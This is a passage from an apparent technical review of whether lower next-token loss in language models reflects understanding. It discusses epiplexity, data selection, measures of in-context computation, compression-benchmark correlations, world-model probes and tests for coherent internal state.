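Measured the same way, with models of up to 160 million parameters and 5 billion tokens of each kind of data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was randomness, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was also a tiny share of the information in text and chess.

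Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text carries over to so many other tasks, while training on images does not. The explanation is plausible, but three kinds of data are too few to test it, and text differs from images in many other ways.

The ranking of data types also depends on how the data is divided into tokens. Here a token was one character of text or one pixel. In estimates from published scaling laws, replacing pixels with codes for larger patches of the image raised the epiplexity considerably. For 32 × 32 images, the formula for unlimited compute gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ bits with these codes, nearly three times the figure for pixels.

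### Choosing training data by epiplexity

If epiplexity measures reusable structure, training on data selected for high epiplexity should produce models that do better on new tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They describe the link between epiplexity and generalisation as largely untested until then.

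In one study, researchers trained separate 124-million-parameter models on the five largest sections of the Pile. Models trained on sections with higher estimated epiplexity had higher average accuracy on seven tests, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers note that this is suggestive at best, because there are only five data points.

The selection method EpiSelect changes the mix of training data during training. If a model has seen n tokens and its final loss falls by δ bits, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows by n × δ. EpiSelect predicts this growth by fitting a scaling law to the loss on each section of the data. It then samples more often from the sections with the largest predicted growth. The scaling law also accounts for the possibility that training on one section lowers the loss on another.

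The main experiment used the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text in 30 sections. One baseline sampled each section in proportion to its size. The other was ADO, an earlier method that favours sections whose loss is falling fastest. Each model trained on 15.7 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracies on ten tasks, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

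| Parameters | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect tied with ADO for the smaller model and beat it by half a point for the larger one. Several tasks were too hard for models of this size. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score about 50%, no model scored above 54%. EpiSelect also differs from ADO in modelling the effects between sections, which could account for some of its lead. The experiment shows that epiplexity is a usable guide for choosing data, but not that it is much better than following the falling loss.

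Su and colleagues did not use the Pile for the main comparison because they found it a poor test of selection methods. A model trained only on the Pile's largest section, a collection of web pages, did better than one trained with ADO.

They also trained one copy of GPT-2 to generate training text for a second copy. The generator's reward was the fall in the second model's loss on a store of the text generated so far. After further training on standard language tasks, the second model averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But text from an ordinary, unrewarded GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, so most of the improvement did not depend on the epiplexity reward. A variant that rewarded the generator using only the current batch drifted towards noise, which shows that a reward for novelty can easily favour randomness.

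Two of the researchers, Shikai Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson, also worked on the original epiplexity paper, so this work is not an independent replication. All the models were small, and the method maximises an approximation to the estimate of epiplexity, not epiplexity itself. Another group has used epiplexity to study models that train on their own output, but according to Su and colleagues, that group only measured it afterwards and did not try to increase it.

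### What can distort the estimate

The area under a loss curve depends on the learner as well as the data. Suppose one run's loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first billion tokens and then stays flat. The area above the final loss is 3.5 billion bits. If a second run has a badly chosen learning rate and its loss takes 2 billion tokens to fall in a straight line to the same final model, the estimate of learned structure doubles to 7 billion bits.

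Finzi and colleagues have a good answer to this in principle. The definition selects the shortest total description. Both final models encode the data equally well, so the slower run has the longer total and is not selected. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the learning rate and other settings, and say better tuning gives more accurate estimates. They believe the remaining errors are too small to change the order of datasets when the gap between them is large.

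The answer doesn't help when there is only one loss curve, the case in which they recommend the area as a rough guide. It also doesn't settle comparisons where one dataset suits the architecture better than another. A large area can mean that there was a lot to learn or that the learner was poor at learning it. In 2020 Whitney and colleagues even treated a small area as desirable, using a similar sum to compare ways of representing data and preferring those that let a model learn a task with less accumulated loss.

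#### More compute can reveal a simpler rule

Epiplexity can also fall when a model gets better. Finzi and colleagues trained models on rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all, ending with the final row.

With little compute, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about how the patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped. These models had probably learned the rule itself, which is short, and applied it repeatedly.

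The model with the true rule has the lower epiplexity, even though most people would say it understands the automaton better. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post explaining the paper, gives a similar example from mathematics. With unlimited time, a short program could list every string of symbols and keep the ones that a proof checker accepts, but a program that has to be fast needs a long list of reusable mathematical patterns.

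Finzi and colleagues reply that such cases are uncommon. They expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data, because the physics that produced it would take too much computation to simulate. That seems right for whole collections of text, but it is less certain for narrow subjects such as arithmetic, where a short method can replace thousands of special cases.

#### Which structure?

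The estimate also doesn't show what the model learned. In Dębowski's Santa Fe process, a model lowers its loss by storing a list of unrelated coin tosses, and these tosses add to the area. A model that learned grammar could have the same epiplexity as one that learned such a list. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't account for content.

Epiplexity can help interpret a predictive gain by showing that a model absorbed a lot of reusable information from its training data, but a separate test is needed to find out whether that information includes a particular rule.

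### Information gained at each token

Epiplexity is a single number for a dataset and a compute budget, so it doesn't show where in a text a trained model picks up something new. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) proposes a way to measure this using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute at each token.

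Computing the PHi loss (for "prediction of hidden states") requires an extra layer in the middle of the model. This layer compresses the hidden state at each token, and the later layers receive only the compressed version. A small network predicts each compressed state from the earlier ones. The PHi loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of the compressed state after the model has processed the token and the distribution predicted beforehand. Training penalises this divergence along with the ordinary loss, which pushes the layer to keep only information that helps with later tokens.

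A random token is hard to predict, but it gives the model nothing to use later, so its PHi loss should be low. Herrmann and colleagues tested this with four kinds of sequence: strings from a small memorised set, purely random tokens, and the outputs of familiar and new automata, which move between states at random and emit a token with each move. The model had seen the familiar automata in training but had to work out the rules of the new ones from the sequence. The ordinary loss was highest for the random tokens, while the PHi loss was high only for the new automata.

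They then checked whether the measure tracks how much there is to work out. An automaton with n states and m possible moves, which uses v of the V tokens in the vocabulary, takes

log₂(ways to choose v tokens from V) + m(2 log₂ n + log₂ v) bits

to describe. With 4 states, 8 moves and 4 tokens out of 16, this comes to about 59 bits. Across 1,000 new automata, the PHi loss rose with the length of the description even after accounting for the ordinary loss, with a partial correlation of 0.37. The relationship is real but loose, since it explains only about 14% of the variation that the ordinary loss leaves unexplained.

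The extra layer can make the model's predictions worse, and the results depend on where it is placed. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler measure that compares predictions instead of hidden states. A small extra module, often a single transformer block, approximates the full model's prediction without using the full model's computation on the latest token. The measure is the KL divergence from the full model's prediction to the module's. If the two predictions agree, the module's smaller computation was enough to reproduce the full model's prediction.

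The module needs the latest token as input. Suppose a model has learned that a text is either random or one token repeated. The second token settles which, giving only about 1 bit of information, but it changes the prediction from uniform to certain, a change of 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. A module without the latest token couldn't make this easy inference, so the divergence would be large. On new automata, the version with the latest token had a partial correlation of 0.52 with description length, while the correlation was negative for the version without it.

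On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo showed slightly more divergence on harder problems (a correlation of 0.18), but its ordinary loss was lower on them. When a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem were compared, the correct one had less divergence 67% of the time and lower ordinary loss 73% of the time. The earlier study, by contrast, found that correct solutions tended to have higher PHi loss in a Llama model. The two studies used different models and different measures. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it.

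Both measures depend on the small network, or module, that serves as the shortcut. A stronger module would match more of the full model's predictions and so lower the divergence, even if the model under study stayed the same. A simple pattern that the module fails to capture can look like difficult computation. The effects on the mathematics problems were similar with modules of several sizes, but a value for a single text is hard to interpret without a comparison text scored with the same module.

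## Testing whether a predictive gain reflects understanding

The last step of the argument is to show that the model represents what produces the text and that its predictions depend on that representation. A gain on fresh text doesn't establish this, even if copying doesn't explain the gain and the model has absorbed a lot of reusable information.

### The argument from the detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known argument that good enough prediction requires understanding. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective announcing the murderer's name. A reader has to follow the plot, the clues and the characters' motives to predict that name. A model that reliably predicts such words has presumably learned something about the events behind the text.

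Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this argument for simple worlds in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their sequences come from a finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states in which each token determines the next state. If a model gives positive probability to exactly the tokens that could come next after every valid history, it can generate all the sequences the automaton allows and no others.

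However, real models are only nearly perfect, and the loss is an average. If eight suspects seem equally likely to a reader who missed the clues, the murderer's name takes 3 bits to encode. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, that adds about 0.00002 bits per token, so a model could get very close to the lowest possible loss without solving any of the murders. Arora and Goyal's reply about pronouns applies here too, since a model that follows the clues should also predict many earlier sentences better. But how much a particular inference lowers the loss depends on how often it improves predictions.

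### Compression and benchmark scores

If better prediction brings understanding, models that need fewer bits to encode text should do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. They measured bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

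The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the benchmark, for example when Huang and colleagues compared bits per character on web pages with mathematics scores. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models gave unusually high probability to benchmark questions and had probably seen some of them in training. They caution that their findings may apply only to well-trained models and fairly short contexts.

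*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* found no clear correlation between bits per character and score when it tested several newer code models on the same kind of Python tests. The researchers then built a broader benchmark that covers writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and briefly trained each model to answer in the right format. Bits per character then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On this fit, equal falls in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so a strong model gains more points than a weak one. The paper reports an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first figure seems to be on a logarithmic scale, so the two are not strictly comparable. Fits to single tasks were clearly worse.

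These results make bits per character a useful guide to benchmark scores, but they are weak evidence of understanding. Differences in model size could explain much of the correlation. The correlation was weak or absent among Schaeffer and Koyejo's models, which differed only in their tokeniser.

### Looking for the state inside the model

Models trained on the board game Othello provide more direct evidence. In 2023 Kenneth Li and other researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers, which could recover which player held each square. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. The intervention is stronger evidence than the probes because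 it shows that the predictions depend on those numbers.

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but a model can only estimate the state of a hidden Markov source, because the source moves between hidden states at random and each token gives only partial evidence about them. The best predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and updates it after every token. Suppose state A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, state B with probability 0.3, and both states are equally likely beforehand. After a 1, the probability that the source was in state A when it emitted the token is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

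With three hidden states, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether this geometry appears inside a transformer trained only on the tokens. For a source called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to at every position. They found a linear projection that maps these numbers to points in a plane, and the points closely resembled the predicted fractal.

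A belief can contain information that doesn't help predict the next symbol. In the XOR source, for example, the first random bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to get the third symbol right.

Probe results need careful interpretation because a probe is itself a trained model. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe's accuracy depends partly on its size and training data, and that it can find information the language model never uses. Instead of using probes, they compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then measured the mutual information between codes from different parts of the computation.

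The states before the output contained information about tokens beyond the next one on tasks that require looking ahead, but mostly about the next token on tasks governed by local syntax. They also kept information about correct continuations that the model did not produce. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only for comparisons within one setting, because its absolute value depends on choices such as the number of codes. Like a probe, the measure can show that information is present but cannot show that the model uses it.

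### Why models learn features the next token does not need

Training for next-token prediction might seem to reward only what helps with the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why other features can form too. They divide the training signal for the internal numbers at a given position into three parts:

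- Direct learning strengthens features that improve the prediction of the next token.
- Pre-caching strengthens features that later positions can read through attention and use in their own predictions.
- Circuit sharing makes a feature that is useful at one position appear at others, because a transformer uses the same weights everywhere.

They prove that these parts add up to the whole training signal. To test what each part does, they used sequences whose first half is random and whose second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. Knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next token in the first half, but the model needs this information to predict the second half. Models represented this information much less well when the researchers blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing. Without pre-caching, the models could not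 learn the task.

Pre-caching also helped models predict ordinary language. Small models trained on children's stories had an average loss of 2.53 with it and 3.29 without it. If those figures are in nats, the difference is 1.1 bits per token. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax seems to develop mainly through direct learning.

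The researchers also trained a transformer on randomly generated Othello games, in which only some squares affect which moves are legal next. At every layer, probes recovered these relevant squares more accurately than the others. The direct signal was positive for the relevant squares and indistinguishable from zero for the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant squares still received a positive signal from pre-caching and circuit sharing, so the model learned them too, but less reliably.

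This answers the objection that next-token training must be short-sighted. It also suggests that a model will tend to miss features of the world that rarely affect any prediction, now or later, because they get little training signal.

### Equal loss, different transfer

Models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial data sources whose true probabilities they could calculate. In one, a random grammar generated each sentence from a tree of hidden symbols. They trained transformers to fill in a missing token until the loss was close to its lowest possible value, 3.196, then fitted a linear classifier to each model's internal activations to identify hidden symbols in the tree.

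| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table stores the true probabilities and uses them as its internal representation. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst transfer. Correct predictions therefore do not guarantee that a model represents the hidden structure in a form other tasks can use.

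Models also differed in transfer when no one had tried to harm it. Larger models did up to 6.9 percentage points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues link this to flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, random variation between training batches keeps moving the weights towards flatter regions even when the loss is at its lowest.

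They illustrate this with strings that contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket missing. One solution counts the brackets. If there is one more closing bracket than opening ones, the missing bracket is an opening one. Another solution combines many random features that give the same answers. Only the counting solution is useful for strings where the numbers don't match. In this setting, the flattest solution includes the feature needed for counting.

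This evidence is limited. The models mostly filled in blanks instead of predicting the next token, the data were simplified, and one of the models in the table was deliberately trained to transfer badly. The effect was also strongest near the loss floor, which models of natural text may not have reached. Still, loss and ability also diverged in newer work on next-token models. The board-first chess models judged positions better despite their higher loss, and HAPAX models did better on some tasks despite being much worse at copying.

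### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can also predict legal moves almost every time without knowing the state. Suppose players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in over 99% of states because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues tested for this problem with taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" and "east". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. For all three, the top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection in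 over 90% of cases.

The researchers then used two stricter measures. Compression precision is the share of cases in which the model allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction recall takes two different states and the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. It is the share of those continuations that the model accepts from the first state and rejects from the second.

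They also tested detours. At each step, with a probability of 1%, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest, varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |

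The shortest-route training sequences averaged about 41 tokens. If the test trips were similar in length, only about a third of them would have included a detour, and the fall from 99% to 69% would mean that nearly every trip with a detour failed.

The map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the result.

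Training on shortest routes may not require a model to learn about detours, since a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that makes the trip longer. But the random-walk model was trained on all kinds of turns, and it still treated equivalent histories differently in half of the cases.

Another reply is that a legal first choice is a much weaker standard than low excess loss. A model can choose legal turns and still give them inaccurate probabilities, so the experiment does not show that a model near the loss floor would have an incoherent map. The stricter measures also depend on the probability above which a turn counted as allowed, normally 1%.

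Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but its compression precision was 0.21, and the best of the eight models reached only 0.53. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

#### Learning a new task from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained model generalises when it learns something new. In the simplest version, they gave each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few labelled sequences. They then checked the labels it gave to other sequences, and repeated the whole procedure with many random labellings.

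Two sequences should always get the same label if they lead to the same state, and different labels about half the time if they lead to different states. Both measures are necessary because a model that gives every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first.

They applied a version of this test to planetary orbits. A transformer learned to predict planets' positions accurately, even in simulated solar systems it had not seen. When they then trained it on a small dataset of gravitational forces, its force predictions were poor. A formula fitted to those predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed depending on which part of the data they used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this failure occurred even with a model the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion training tokens, and that the reason was unclear.

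Part of the reason may be that predicting positions does not require knowing the force. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model can predict the orbit well without working out the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force with Newton's formula. Kepler also described the orbits accurately without a law of gravity. The experiment is good evidence that accurate orbit prediction does not by itself lead to Newton's law, but a model trained on data that depend more on the forces might do better.

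In Othello, the models tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the positions of the pieces. This fits what Rofin and colleagues found, that squares with no effect on the next move get a weaker training signal. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, models whose generalisations followed the true state more closely also did better on new tasks that depend on that state. The test therefore measures something useful that the loss on the original task may not reflect.

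### Rare errors and jagged competence

Rare errors barely change the average loss, even when they are much larger than the single bit lost on Winograd's pronoun. If a model gives the correct token only 1/1,024 of the probability it should, its loss on that token rises by 10 bits. If this happens on one token in 10,000, it adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 bits per token to the average, which is less than 0.04% of a loss of 2.7 bits per token. Fixing the error would lower the average by as much as improving every prediction by 0.001 bits.

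Such a small change is also hard to measure. Suppose the difference between two models' surprisals has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across tokens. Even if the tokens were independent, it would take about a million of them to reduce the standard error of the mean to 0.0005 bits. A test set of difficult cases would show the 10-bit difference after only a few examples.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this problem in a task where the correct probabilities are known for every history. "Jagged competence" means low average error combined with failures on particular inputs. In each round, the network reads a board of four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. The total in the first slot makes the board low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged.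 The mode sets the probabilities for the next board:

| Mode | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Three small recurrent networks had average excess losses of 0.00030, 0.00007 and 0.00021 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that sees only the current board. But on specially constructed histories, such as a high board followed by several neutral ones, each network's worst prediction was off by about 0.25 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. This exceeded the limit of 0.02 that Tsiokos had set.

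An error of 0.25 is exactly the difference between the two rows of the table, so these predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the mode backwards. Such a mistake produces an average excess of ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + ¼ log₂ ½ = 0.25 bits. A network with an average excess of 0.0003 bits could therefore make it about once in 830 predictions. Long runs of neutral boards are much rarer; the chance of eight in a row is 1 in 65,536. The network with the lowest average excess also did no better in its worst case than the others.

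A probe could read the total in the first slot from these networks on 97–98% of boards. In a later experiment, three similar networks misclassified 473 boards between them, and 433 of these mistakes were near the cut-offs between categories, where only 930 of the 24,435 possible boards lie. The networks had learned the quantity needed for the task, but imprecisely near the cut-offs, where a small error can change the category.

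Further experiments tested separately whether networks had the right information and whether they used it well. Connecting a network's own learned totals to its prediction reduced misreadings by a factor of 2.8 to 17. Supplying the exact totals reduced misreadings to two or fewer, but two of three networks still failed at least one prediction test. Extra training on long neutral runs did not fully solve the problem either, and none of the nine networks trained this way passed.

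Tsiokos's single-author preprint covers one artificial task, with networks of about 40,000 parameters and three random seeds per condition. The constructed histories show that failures exist, but they don't show how often failures would occur in normal use. It is also untested whether large language models fail for the same reasons. But the calculation about averages applies to a model of any size.

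### A sequence of tests

Four tests can help show whether a predictive gain reflects understanding. Each requires a specific claim about what the model has learned, such as a street map, the rules of a game or who is sitting where.

#### Compare models with the same loss

A researcher can compare two models that reach the same loss in bits per token in different ways, such as a large model and a smaller one trained for longer, on tasks that depend on the claimed structure. If one model does clearly better, loss alone does not measure the ability these tasks require. If the models in each of several such pairs do equally well, loss is a reasonable proxy for that ability among similar models. Equal scores still do not show that either model understands the structure, because both could have failed to learn the same part of it.

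#### Change the data but keep the rule

The next test uses situations that were rare in training but follow the same rule, such as detours on an unchanged map. The loss may rise only because the new data are less predictable, so the researcher should measure excess loss where the true probabilities are known, or compare the model with one trained on the new kind of data.

If the excess stays small, the model has learned something that holds beyond its training data, at least for this change. If the excess rises sharply, the model's success depended on features of that data. Even then, the model may represent the state correctly and fail at a later step, as some of the networks with exact totals did.

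#### Check equivalent histories

The researcher then prepares pairs of histories that lead to the same state and pairs that lead to different ones. In the seating puzzle, "Anna is in seat 1, Ben is in seat 2" and the same facts in reverse order should give the same answer about who is in seat 3. Comparing answers is better than comparing the next few words, because sentence order can legitimately affect the wording that follows. The researcher should also compare predictions several steps ahead, since different states often allow the same next token.

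If the model makes matching predictions for equivalent histories and different predictions for histories that lead to different states, it behaves as though it tracks the state in the cases tested. A large enough lookup table could do the same. If the model makes conflicting predictions for equivalent histories, it does not have a coherent map of the states, even if its average loss is low.

#### Change the internal state

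The last test changes the supposed internal state while keeping the input the same. If a probe finds numbers that seem to represent an Othello board, the researcher edits them to represent another board. The model should then predict moves that are legal on the new board, and unrelated information should stay the same. Edits of the same size in random directions should not have this effect. The researcher should also try the method on a network known to use such a state, to check that the method can detect one.

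A successful intervention shows that the predictions depend on the internal state, as the fifth step of the argument requires, but only for the state and situations tested. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When Tsiokos swapped the internal numbers for one slot's total in networks trained on a related task, between 188 and 436 of 1,024 swaps also changed the total for another slot. The networks may still have used the totals, because the swap may have targeted the wrong combination of numbers.
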